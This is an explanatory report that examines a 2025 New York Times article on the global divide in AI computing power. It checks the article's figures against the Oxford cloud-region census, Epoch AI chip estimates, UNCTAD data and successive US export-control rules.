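# Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur on the global divide in AI computing power

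## What the 2025 article reported

On June 23, 2025, The New York Times published "A.I. Computing Power Is Splitting the World Into Haves and Have-Nots," by Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur. They argued that artificial intelligence has created a new digital divide between the few countries with enough computing power to build advanced AI systems and the many without it. They wrote that the rest of the world is now split between countries that rely on China and countries that rely on the United States. The NZ Herald also carried the article.

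The Times hired Satariano in 2018 to cover European technology from London (Roush, 2018, *NY Times hires Bloomberg’s Satariano to cover tech in Europe*). Mozur covered technology in Asia for eight years before becoming the paper's global technology correspondent in January 2023, a job that includes covering the geopolitical contest over new technology (Roush, 2023, *Mozur named global tech correspondent at NY Times*).

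### Compute, and why it costs so much

"Compute" is the industry's word for the specialized computing power needed to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from graphics processing units, or GPUs, which are chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips.

AI developers need these chips at two stages. During training, engineers build a model by running large amounts of data through many chips at once and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output improves. During inference, the finished model runs on chips to answer users' requests, which continues for as long as people use it. A country that does not aim to build its own chatbot still needs chips somewhere if its hospitals, banks and universities want to use one.

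Most organizations rent the chips they use over the internet from a cloud provider, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei or Tencent. Much of the article is about why this is a poor substitute for having the machines nearby, even though a university in Argentina can in principle rent the same GPU as a firm in California.

The largest AI data centers cost tens of billions of dollars and have the power capacity of a small country, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks such sites through satellite images, permits and company statements. Chips account for much of the expense. Landymore wrote in *AI Is Turbocharging Global Inequality*, a report on the Times article, that GPUs cost tens of thousands of dollars each and a single data center may hold tens of thousands of them.

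OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, shows how much money and electricity AI computing can require. For its first building, with about 50,000 chips, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives an estimated cost of $3.9 billion and a power draw of 103 megawatts for the computers alone. That comes to roughly $78,000 and two kilowatts per chip, about the draw of an electric kettle running continuously. Abilene has eight such buildings, and cooling and other equipment bring the whole site to about 1.2 gigawatts. It belongs to Stargate, a $500 billion program of OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The seven American Stargate sites together should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) compares with the peak demand of New York City. At least three of the seven will burn natural gas on site because the wait for a grid connection is so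 long, and countries with unreliable grids are at a large disadvantage in building such sites.

### Texas and Córdoba

Satariano and Mozur began with two men, one of them Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In May 2025 he toured the construction site of a computing hub in Texas that was bigger than Central Park and had its own natural gas plant. The reporters put its cost at an estimated $60 billion and expected it to be among the most powerful hubs ever built. They wrote that it could be finished in 2026.

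At around the same time, one of the most advanced AI computing hubs in Argentina was in a converted room at the National University of Córdoba, with wires running between aging AI chips and servers. Nicolás Wolovick, who ran the hub and teaches computer science at the university, told Satariano and Mozur, "We are losing."

The forecasts about Texas have held up well. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings at Abilene began operating around November 1, 2026. The site now has computing power equal to about a million H100s, Nvidia's 2022 chip and a common unit for comparing AI hardware. Epoch AI ranks it third among known AI data centers by the power its computers draw, behind SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis and the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic.

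The price is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that the finished site will cost $31.2 billion, about half the reporters' figure. They did not break their figure down, so the two numbers may cover different things. OpenAI had also planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but moved that capacity to other locations, and Microsoft took on a 900-megawatt project next door. The contrast with a converted room in Córdoba holds even at half the reported price.

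Wolovick directed the university's high-performance computing center, which has managed the school's shared machines since 2013, according to CCAD's *Informe de gestión 2023* (2023). He told the reporters that he has little compute to offer and that his best students often move to Europe or the United States, where GPUs are more accessible. "Sometimes I want to cry, but I don't give up," said Wolovick, who keeps asking for more GPUs.

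The biggest improvement in Wolovick's position has since come as a gift from Europe, a much larger machine for his university. Helvetios, a 288-node supercomputer donated from Switzerland, triples the university's computing capacity, García Iturriza reported in *La UNC triplica su capacidad de cálculo con Helvetios*. It was presented in Córdoba at Latin America's main conference on high-performance computing, according to Canal-AR's *En el marco de CARLA 2026, Argentina suma la supercomputadora Helvetios* (2026). A node is one computer in a linked cluster, so the node count doesn't show how many GPUs the machine has, and GPUs are what Wolovick wanted.

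His room was never Argentina's only source of computing power. The government has signed an agreement to let companies use the national supercomputer, Clementina XXI, for work that includes AI projects, according to Canal-AR's *El Estado abre el acceso a la supercomputadora Clementina XXI*. In *Argentina como hub de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the foreign ministry (Cancillería) argued that the country could become a regional or even global AI hub, and listed qualified people first among its advantages.

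Those are the people Wolovick sees leaving. Satariano and Mozur gave no figures for departures, and the article's only evidence of an Argentine brain drain is one professor's account. The account is credible, but it can't show how many would stay if they had better computers, because students also go abroad for pay, particular supervisors and stable research budgets.

### The argument

For a decade the digital divide had seemed to be closing. About 68 percent of the world's population used the internet in 2024, up from 33 percent in 2012, and anyone who had a computer and could code could start a company cheaply. Mobile payments in Africa and ride-hailing in Southeast Asia developed under those conditions. Satariano and Mozur contend that AI reverses the trend because competing now requires a data center full of scarce chips.

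Satariano and Mozur begin their argument with geography. Only 32 countries host large AI data centers, by an Oxford University count, and Africa and South America have almost none. Other measures also show an uneven spread. As of June 2025, high-income countries had 97 percent of the capacity of the world's 500 leading high-performance computing systems, according to the World Bank. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). These figures count different kinds of machines, so they cannot be combined into a single measure of each country's share.

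Ownership is even more concentrated, with American and Chinese companies operating more than 90 percent of the data centers that other organizations use for AI work. A country may therefore host a hub but have little control over it. Newcomers face soaring chip prices and a queue for orders, and they also have to find power and water. They must compete with Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had pledged to spend more than $300 billion in 2025, much of it on AI infrastructure. That sum approaches Canada's national budget. Harvard's Kempner Institute alone has more computing power than all the African-owned facilities in Africa combined, according to one survey of the largest supercomputers.

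Everyone else has to rent computing power from a distance or try to buy chips. Renting can mean high costs, slow connections, foreign laws and exposure to decisions that American or Chinese companies make for their own reasons. Qhala, a Kenyan start-up, schedules its work for when American programmers are asleep. Buying chips involves governments, because the U.S. government uses export controls to decide which foreign buyers can get the most powerful ones.

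Satariano and Mozur reported that a shortage of computing power limits countries' scientific work, the growth of their young companies and their ability to keep talent, and that some officials in these countries feel beholden to foreign companies and governments.

The article's evidence is stronger for the divide itself than for the harm it causes. Another team could repeat the count of data centers and check who operates them. Satariano and Mozur supported their account of the harm with the examples of Córdoba, two start-ups in Kenya and some worried officials. They did not estimate how much research a country loses, or how many companies fail, for lack of GPUs. They also noted that the most used AI systems work better in English and Chinese, the languages of the places where compute is concentrated, but this correlation does not show that the location of compute is the cause. English supplies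 an enormous share of the text available for training, and a chatbot trained on that text would favor English wherever its data center was.

### Who said what

The reporting was based on data that Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu had gathered at Oxford and on interviews with more than two dozen technology executives and experts across 20 countries.

Satariano and Mozur wrote in their own voice that AI has created a new divide, that the world has split into two camps, and that export controls let the United States pick winners. These are the article's strongest claims, and the people quoted in it mostly made narrower ones.

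Lacina Koné, who runs Smart Africa, a group that coordinates digital policy across the continent, came closest to stating the article's thesis when he spoke of "a computing divide at the heart of the AI revolution." He also framed the divide politically, as a matter of sovereignty and not only of hardware.

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, agreed that many countries want infrastructure as a form of sovereignty and that Africa could fall further behind. But he pointed to a different obstacle, the lack of reliable electricity in many places there. If Smith is right, shipping GPUs or changing American trade rules would not close the gap. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the danger was that benefits would not spread widely, and that his company had begun adapting its products to local needs and languages. That would give people better access to OpenAI's systems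 without giving their governments any control over the machines. Jay Puri, who runs Nvidia's global business, said the company was working with various countries to build up their AI offerings and called the task "absolutely a challenge."

None of the four disputed that the gap exists, but all of them have reason to want more data centers. Smith, Lehane and Puri work for companies that sell what a country would need to catch up, and Koné's organization is looking for hardware. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from people with nothing to gain.

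The article also quotes no Chinese official or executive, so its account of the Chinese camp comes from that camp's customers and from the reporters. Of the nine cloud providers in the Oxford data, only Microsoft and the Swiss firm Exoscale have someone on the record. The other seven, including all three Chinese companies, declined to comment.

### The United Nations figure

Satariano and Mozur cited an April 2025 United Nations warning to show how concentrated AI has become. They wrote that just 100 companies, mostly in the United States and China, were behind 40 percent of global investment in the technology, but the underlying report does not support that wording.

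The number comes from the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. UNCTAD wrote that 100 companies accounted for over 40 percent of the world's business investment in research and development across all industries in 2022. Software and computer services, the category that contains most AI development, made up about a quarter of what those companies spent, pharmaceuticals and biotechnology 23 percent, and cars and car parts 17 percent. The part of the claim about American and Chinese companies is sound, since they accounted for about 62 percent of the group's spending.

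UNCTAD drew on a European Commission ranking of the 2,500 companies with the largest R&D budgets. *The 2023 EU Industrial R&D Investment Scoreboard* (Nindl, Confraria and colleagues, 2023) found that the top 50 companies in that ranking accounted for 40 percent of the 2,500 companies' R&D spending. This result and UNCTAD's can both be true if UNCTAD was measuring against all business R&D in the world, of which the 2,500 companies account for a little over 80 percent.

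The mistake may have come from a story on UNCTAD's website, *AI market projected to hit $4.8 trillion by 2033*, which attributes 40 percent of global *AI* research and development to the same 100 companies, roughly as the reporters did. UNCTAD's press release, *AI’s $4.8 trillion future* (2025), has the correct phrase, "global corporate R&D spending," and UN Geneva's *AI’s $4.8 trillion future* (2025) has an equivalent one.

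The correct figure still shows that a few very large companies dominate corporate research. It doesn't measure investment in AI or spending on chips and data centers, which goes mostly to construction and equipment, not research. The reporters' other claim from the UN, that the biggest technology companies are "gaining control over the technology's future," does match the report. But UNCTAD based that judgment largely on market dominance, and Satariano and Mozur relied on Oxford for evidence about the machines themselves.

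## How the world's AI data centers were counted

Cloud companies keep the number of AI chips at each of their sites secret. But they have to tell customers which chips are available to rent and where, and the Oxford researchers built their count from that information.

### The first census

Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), mapped where customers could rent AI chips in October 2023. They looked at Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. These six companies have the great majority of the public cloud market, where "public" means that any paying customer can use the machines. From the companies' websites and ordering pages, the researchers listed every cloud region, a group of connected data centers in one area that a customer has to pick when renting a machine. They then noted which of five Nvidia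 chips each region offered and added up the results by country.

The regions offered only three of the five chips. The V100 dates from 2017 and the A100 from 2020, and the H100 was the most powerful chip for training at the time. Nvidia had designed the other two, the A800 and H800, to stay within American limits on exports to China.

The list had 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips. China had 27 and the United States 22, together almost as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. The American regions had better chips. Eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States and the ninth was in the Netherlands, while two-thirds of China's regions had only V100s.

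Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries into three groups by the best chip available for hire. The 17 countries in the "Compute North" had A100s or H100s, which are powerful enough to train large models. The 13 in the "Compute South" had only V100s, which are better suited to running finished models. All other countries were in the "Compute Desert," where none of the six companies offered any of these chips.

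The names are only roughly geographic. India is in the Compute North, and Switzerland is in the Compute South. Taiwan is also in the Compute South, although its company TSMC dominates advanced chip manufacturing. The Desert includes Norway and the United Arab Emirates as well as most of Africa. Israel, Italy and Sweden each qualified for the Compute North with a single region, so one company's decision to install newer chips could move a country from one group to another.

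American export controls explain why China had older chips, but not why Brazil and Indonesia did. The researchers also interviewed ten people from cloud companies, policy and research, and some gave another reason. Developers can usually train models in a distant data center with little loss of performance, so cloud companies put their best chips in a few very large sites, mostly in the United States, where demand began. Companies have a reason to place modest chips for inference closer to their users, because the delay makes a voice assistant more annoying to use if every answer has to cross an ocean.

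### The version behind the article

Satariano and Mozur used a later count, from *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025) by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu. The three researchers studied how much control countries have over compute, based on where it is located, who owns it and who supplies the chips. They added three European providers, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, to the original six. The nine companies have about 70 percent of the global market, and the data are as of the end of 2024.

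ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the researchers found 225 cloud regions, 132 of them with AI chips. These 132 are the "AI computing hubs" in Satariano and Mozur's article, which reported that American companies ran 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. American companies therefore ran 66 percent of the hubs, and American and Chinese companies together ran 95 percent, consistent with the article's "more than 90 percent."

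The 95 percent figure covers only nine companies. Hawkins and colleagues chose providers from the United States, China and Europe because those places account for 78 percent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure. This excluded Korean and Indian providers, however many chips they had, and the researchers acknowledged that smaller local companies may matter in their home markets. They also left out Oracle and CoreWeave, two large American providers, so it is hard to know whether a full count would raise or lower the American share.

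The counts are very different when the same hubs are sorted by location. ITPro lists 27 in the European Union, 26 in the United States and 22 in China. Together these three had 57 percent of the hubs, which is probably why the article named them as the biggest beneficiaries, with more than half of the most powerful data centers.

Companies often run hubs outside their home countries. American companies ran 87 hubs, 63 of them abroad and 24 at home, so foreign companies must have run the other two of the 26 hubs in the United States. European companies ran only six hubs worldwide, so they ran at most six of the 27 in the European Union. Outside the United States, American companies ran 63 of 106 hubs, or 59 percent. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), which covers 775 data center projects outside the United States, puts the American share at 48 percent by investment value.

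### Why the number of countries varies

The researchers added three providers between the two studies, so the increase from 30 countries to 32 doesn't show a trend. The list of countries also changed more than the totals did. In 2023 Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a region with V100s, but in the later study Brazil was the only host in South America. Cloud companies may have withdrawn the V100, which was seven years old by then, though none of the sources gives a reason.

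China's total fell from 27 hubs to 22, and the European Union's rose from 11 to 27. The three new European providers account for at most six of the 16 additional hubs. Some of the rest is probably real growth, but a fair comparison would need the same companies and the same list of chips in both years.

Some reports of the 2025 study, including ITPro's and Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, give 33 countries instead of 32. The most likely explanation is Hong Kong, which the researchers listed separately from mainland China in their first census, partly because cloud companies do. Voronoi groups the two together in its text, and *Visualizing The World's AI Compute Hubs* (Durden, 2025) gives the United States and China a total of 50 hubs, two more than the study's 26 and 22. If the reporters treated Hong Kong as part of China, 33 would become 32. Hong Kong cannot explain why Deloitte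 gives 34 for the same study.

These figures are now almost two years old. Six large providers opened 15 new cloud regions in 2025, up from eight in 2024, according to S&P Global (2026). Not every new region has AI chips, but a repeat of the census would probably add countries.

### What the number of hubs leaves out

A hub with a hundred chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. South Africa's four hubs put it level with South Korea and Australia and among the top 13 countries, iAfrica reported. The ranking is correct, but it can't show whether the three countries have similar computing power.

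Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked their ten interviewees, three of whom worked for large cloud companies, about chip numbers, but none was willing or able to give any. They said that supplies differ greatly between regions, and that in some places only a few customers can use the chips at once. The interviewees generally agreed that an American region was likely to have more of any given chip than a region elsewhere. Chinese regions might have more V100s, to make up for that chip's lower performance. The researchers concluded that counting chips would probably make the concentration look stronger.

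The census also covers only chips for rent. Meta was investing in 340,000 Nvidia chips at the time, but it had no cloud business and so no hubs. Finland was in the Compute Desert even though it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs from Nvidia's competitor AMD. Wolovick's room in Córdoba would not count as a hub. Abilene would not count either, because Oracle is not one of the nine providers.

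The first census left out Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, for what the researchers described as logistical reasons. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has since adopted and automated the Oxford method. Its software queries the cloud companies' systems directly and includes chips designed by Google and Amazon, according to the OECD's notes on the data, but it still can't count the chips at each site.

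### Estimates of the chips themselves

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses mostly revenue figures to estimate how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered. It then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures and analysts' reports. To add up different chips, it compares the maximum speed of each with that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s.

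They assign rented chips to the owner, so most of what OpenAI and Anthropic use is counted under their cloud providers. They do not track where the chips are. Their results are uncertain because buyers rarely publish how many chips they have. The central estimate for Google's TPUs is almost 4 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that their share was 63 percent in early 2024. At the end of 2025 Google had about a quarter of the total, most of it in TPUs. The first Oxford census had left out these chips, which made up nearly a fifth of the world total two years later.

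By August 2026 the Times reporters were using chip estimates too. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues wrote, citing Epoch AI, that American companies control about 80 percent of AI computing power. This is compatible with the figure for the five largest owners, because CoreWeave and other smaller owners are also American. The reporters put the European Union's share at 5 percent, citing a report by AI developers and policy experts in the region.

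The European Union therefore had a fifth of the Oxford hubs but has only about a twentieth of the computing power. The 2025 article correctly ranked it with the United States and China as a place where people can rent AI chips, but that ranking was misleading as a measure of computing power, and the later article corrects it.

| Measure | United States | China | Europe | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
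| Hubs by location, end of 2024 | 20% | 17% | 20% (EU) | ITPro |
| Performance of AI clusters by location, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | not given | Epoch AI |
| Hubs by operator, end of 2024 | 66% | 30% | 5% | NZ Herald |
| Computing power by owner, end of 2025 | about 80% | just over 5% | not given | Satariano and colleagues; Epoch AI |

China's share is 15 percent by location but only a little over 5 percent by ownership. Differences in date and method probably explain the gap. The location estimate comes from a list of known clusters, while the ownership estimate comes from worldwide chip sales over a longer period in which China's share was falling. Chips that Chinese companies keep abroad can't explain the gap, because they would raise the ownership figure and not the location figure. The location data for China are also thin. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) shows China's share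 climbing to about 40 percent in early 2022 and then shrinking, but the authors were unsure whether the rise was real.

Satariano and colleagues reported that Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, almost five times the 244,000 they had at the beginning of 2024. Over roughly the same period, the world total grew from 2.4 million to about 20 million, so China's share fell from about 10 percent to about 6 percent. The reporters described the 20 million as the number of AI chips in data centers "today," but Epoch AI describes it as the computing power sold by the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents, and estimates that about 16 million of those were running.

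These figures leave out smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. Even 100,000 H100s would add only about half a percentage point to China's share. Nobody has a comparable figure for the rented chips, which could matter more.

Jordan Nanos, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Satariano and colleagues that the American lead in data centers would most likely grow for another four to five years. He expected China to start closing the gap after that, once it produces its own chips at scale. Spending plans support his forecast that the lead will grow. Five American companies were on course to spend about $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with $111 billion in AI investment by Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba. American policy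 could also affect when China starts to catch up. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia was preparing in April 2026 to sell China its H200, a more advanced chip than the H20 it had sold there before.

### Data centers of every kind

Many data centers have little to do with AI, and counts that include them produce different rankings. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, counted 1,244 large data centers of all kinds, nearly 60 percent of them outside the United States, a figure the Times used in an October 2025 article. The United States therefore had a little over 40 percent of the sites. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* cites an earlier Synergy report on 1,136 such sites, which found that the United States had 54 percent of their capacity. The two counts are from different dates, but they suggest that American sites are larger than average.

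Including smaller sites changes the order again. Euronews (2026), using figures from the data company Cloudscene, reported that the United States had 5,427 data centers in 2025, Germany 529, the United Kingdom 523 and China 449. China comes fourth because this list counts an ordinary server hall the same as the whole Abilene site. Satariano and colleagues used a similar figure, about 5,500, to show how far the United States is ahead of the rest of the world, including China. Their estimate of chip ownership is much better evidence of that lead, because a count that puts Germany above China is a poor measure of who can train a large model.

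## How a lack of computing power becomes dependence, and who sets the rules

A country without AI chips can rent them from abroad, buy its own, or let a foreign company build a data center within its borders. Satariano and Mozur described problems with all three options. The rules on buying chips have changed several times since then.

### Renting from Nairobi

Qhala is a Kenyan start-up building a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, for African languages. Its founder, Shikoh Gitau, is a former Google engineer. "Proximity is essential," she told the reporters, but Qhala has no computing power nearby and rents from data centers outside Africa. Employees cram their work into the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and data moves faster between continents.

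Interviewees told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that proximity matters less for training than for inference. During training, the chips exchange data with each other constantly but with the developer only occasionally. Someone in Nairobi can upload the data, start the run and download the finished model weeks later. A signal in an optical fiber takes at least 0.12 seconds to travel from Nairobi to the American East Coast and back. That delay is negligible in a training run but noticeable in a spoken conversation.

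According to the reporters, Qhala's difficulty was moving data. That can make remote training frustrating for a small team that keeps uploading new text, running short experiments and checking the results. But a faster internet connection might fix much of this without any GPUs in Kenya. It is also unclear why Qhala didn't rent in South Africa, which had four hubs at the end of 2024. The reason may be price or the type of chip, since South Africa's only hub in the 2023 census had nothing newer than V100s. At least for training, the evidence better supports calling local computing power useful than calling it essential.

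Some organizations need nearby chips for legal reasons. One interviewee said that some European organizations need to train large models on data that cannot leave Europe. A Kenyan hospital under a similar rule would need chips in Kenya, even if it had a good connection to data centers in Virginia.

### Permission to buy chips

Because American companies design most AI chips, American export law applies to those chips worldwide. The U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and extended the restrictions to more countries a year later.

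In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) divided all countries into three groups. It required a license to send advanced chips anywhere, with exceptions. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, kept what the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called "essentially unrestricted access." China and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed under the existing strict rules. Buyers everywhere else could import small quantities if the exporter notified the Bureau, and larger quantities up to a fixed national allocation for 2025 to 2027. To get more, a buyer had to accept security measures and win approved status.

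Kenya was in this middle group, although its president, William Ruto, had been Joe Biden's guest at a state dinner in Washington several months earlier. Satariano and Mozur used Kenya's omission from the favored list to show that trade limits had left even friendly countries out of the AI race. But the list was short and also left out Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel, so the omission is weak evidence of how Washington saw Kenya in particular.

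The ranking also had almost no time to do harm. Exporters did not have to comply until May 15, 2025, and that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The Times article, published in June, did not mention the reversal. Uncertainty about the rule may have put off some investors, but the ranking can't explain why Kenya had so few chips.

The rules in force in late 2026 drop the ranking but regulate data centers more closely. They took effect on November 19, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau formally removed most of the January 2025 rule and restored the earlier license requirements for China and other restricted countries. It then added five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of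 AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the official reason was a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to these countries would end up somewhere else.

The five countries include Brazil, the only South American country with a hub in the 2025 Oxford study, but not Kenya. American companies in the five countries are largely exempt from the rule if the exporter reports the sale. A Brazilian cloud provider may therefore need a license for chips that an American competitor in São Paulo can import without one. This gives Brazil a reason to rely on American operators, whatever effect the rule has on smuggling.

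The rule also covers who uses the chips. An exporter now needs a license for any data center in the world if it knows that the site will provide "significant" compute, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies from China or another embargoed country. The requirement also applies if a data center takes on such customers later, even if the chips' current owner had no part in the original sale. Sites that already serve these customers have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions." A Malaysian company that owns its data center and chips can therefore still need Washington's approval to serve some of its customers. The rule aims to stop companies from remotely using chips they cannot import, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

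In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security had already changed how it reviews certain chip sales to China, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In May, its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licenses. Counting the ranking and its abandonment, that makes five announcements in under two years. A data center takes longer than that to plan, finance and build, so the unpredictability may do more damage than any single limit.

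### When the operator is foreign

Hawkins and colleagues treat territory, ownership and chip supply as three separate levels of compute sovereignty, and a country can do well on one and badly on another. If a Swiss company fills a data center in Zurich with Nvidia chips, Switzerland controls the site and the operator but depends on the United States for the hardware.

Of the countries that host AI computing hubs, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries also have domestic operators in the Oxford data, ITPro reported. However, the nine providers in the data all come from those places. Independence in chips is even harder to achieve. Most of the hubs use Nvidia chips, which leaves Europe dependent on an American supplier, and even the United States depends on Taiwan to manufacture them.

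A foreign operator matters because it is still subject to its home country's laws. The U.S. CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American law enforcement agencies to issue warrants for data that American companies hold, wherever the data center is. An American company's site in Frankfurt is therefore subject to both German law and American warrants. China's National Intelligence Law may have a similar reach, according to Lehdonvirta and colleagues.

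The CLOUD Act covers access to data and does not let the US government shut down a foreign customer's machines. The companies that provide the computing power, however, can cut customers off. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, cite Microsoft, which ended an Israeli military unit's access to one of its cloud services in 2025. A government may approve of that decision and still worry that a company has the power to make the next one.

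The broadest attempt to measure foreign operation of data centers is *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, by Aris Richardson and seven colleagues. In 2024 they searched for data center projects in 193 countries, leaving out the United States. For each country, they asked an AI search tool the same question about "sovereign compute projects", ran ordinary searches where it found nothing clear, and checked every entry by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They recorded who ran each project and used the investment in it as a rough stand-in for its computing power.

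American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of the total value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of the value was 56 percent. Domestic companies accounted for 11 percent of the total value and Chinese companies for 5 percent, most of it inside China.

The team could not identify an operator for another 36 percent of the value. The American share could therefore be anywhere from 48 percent, if none of those operators is American, to 84 percent, if all of them are. Among projects with a known operator, it was about 75 percent. The sample is also biased. Chinese projects often go unreported, some of the planned sites may never open, and asking about "sovereign" projects tends to turn up the ones that governments and large companies like to publicize.

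Richardson's team then estimated that the U.S. government could claim some legal authority over 76 percent of the world's computing power. They took a market estimate that 54 percent of data center capacity is in the United States and added 48 percent of the remainder. The 76 percent estimate is much less reliable than the 48 percent figure because it combines two different kinds of data and carries over the gaps in both. A legal claim is also weaker than control, because when two governments have authority over the same building, the result depends on treaties, the company's cooperation and how hard each government is willing to press its claim.

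### Two suppliers, but not quite two camps

The data on operators give some support to the article's picture of one camp relying on the United States and another on China. In the 775-project study, 26 countries had investment linked to American but not Chinese operators, and eight had investment linked to Chinese but not American operators. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both.

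The researchers apparently linked no investment to either in the remaining 84 of the 123 countries. Singapore and Malaysia are also missing from the mixed group, although Satariano and Mozur reported that Amazon, Google, Alibaba and ByteDance were building data centers there.

The division looks even weaker at the level of chips, because a country that relied on a Chinese cloud provider usually relied on American hardware too. At the end of 2024, Chinese companies ran 19 hubs outside China, and 16 of them used Nvidia chips, bought before American restrictions came in.

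China has been trying to change this. Its state-backed loans have helped Chinese companies sell networking equipment and data centers abroad. Lacina Koné of Smart Africa told the reporters that "Africa will strike a deal with whoever can give access to GPUs." He said African policymakers were talking with Huawei about refitting data centers with Chinese chips.

In August 2026, Huawei made a firm offer to supply Egypt with 2,008 of its Ascend AI chips. According to Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, 1,408 would go into a cloud for training models and 600 into two clusters for inference. Together they would have only as much computing power as a few hundred of Nvidia's best GPUs. The order would still be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips for AI data centers outside China, after more than a year of failed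 attempts in the Gulf and Southeast Asia. By summer 2026, the opening that Satariano and Mozur described in 2025 had produced very little.

The State Department still took Huawei's bid seriously enough to begin putting together a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, Stan (2026) reported in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. Egypt was meanwhile getting an Nvidia-powered data center from Vodafone, the African technology company Cassava and the Egyptian manufacturer Elsewedy, according to Tanner in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt*. Egypt looks more like a customer with two competing suppliers than a member of either camp.

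The competition is spreading. Huawei is considering Ascend chips for Latin America, its regional cloud chief told Patrick (2026) in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*. The United States has also adopted China's practice of lending. *ExIm prepares US$100m loan for Africell to not buy Chinese gear* (Tanner) describes a planned US government loan meant to discourage an African phone company from buying Chinese network equipment.

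Buying from both sides is close to the "managed interdependence" that Brookings (2026), an American research institute, recommends. It advises countries to map what they depend on, spread their purchases among several suppliers and insist on systems they can move between suppliers. Not everyone is free to do this. An Emirati company had to promise to keep out Chinese technology before it could get American chips. The two-camps description is closer to what Washington would like than to what most countries are doing.

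China also requires permission to export some technologies. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what users see in apps such as TikTok, to its list of export-controlled technologies. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released AI models for anyone to download, but Beijing could add more AI technology to the list. A government that turns to China to avoid American licensing might then need Beijing's permission.

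### Who governs AI

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centers it needs. Code and data are easy to copy and hide, but training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of chips in a building that draws megawatts of electricity. The government of the country where that building stands can set conditions on its use.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe how a country could use the cloud regions on its territory to regulate AI. When a developer sends an algorithm and training data to a cloud region, the host country could require an audit and a certificate that both comply with local rules before training starts. Without the certificate, the developer couldn't train the model there. Countries with only older chips could still decide which finished systems run on local machines. Poor countries with no cloud regions would have few ways to regulate AI through compute.

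The closest existing measure they mention is a modest one in Norway, which requires data center operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. The researchers counted Norway as part of the "Compute Desert" at the time, so a country can begin regulating data centers before the big cloud companies offer any AI chips there.

Audits before training would be much harder for a small country to impose. If distance barely affects training, a developer that dislikes one country's audit can train its model in another, just as Qhala can train its model abroad. Israel and Sweden each had one region with suitable chips in 2023, and neither could have insisted on an audit for long if a large customer objected. The United States could have, because no other country had enough capacity to take over the work.

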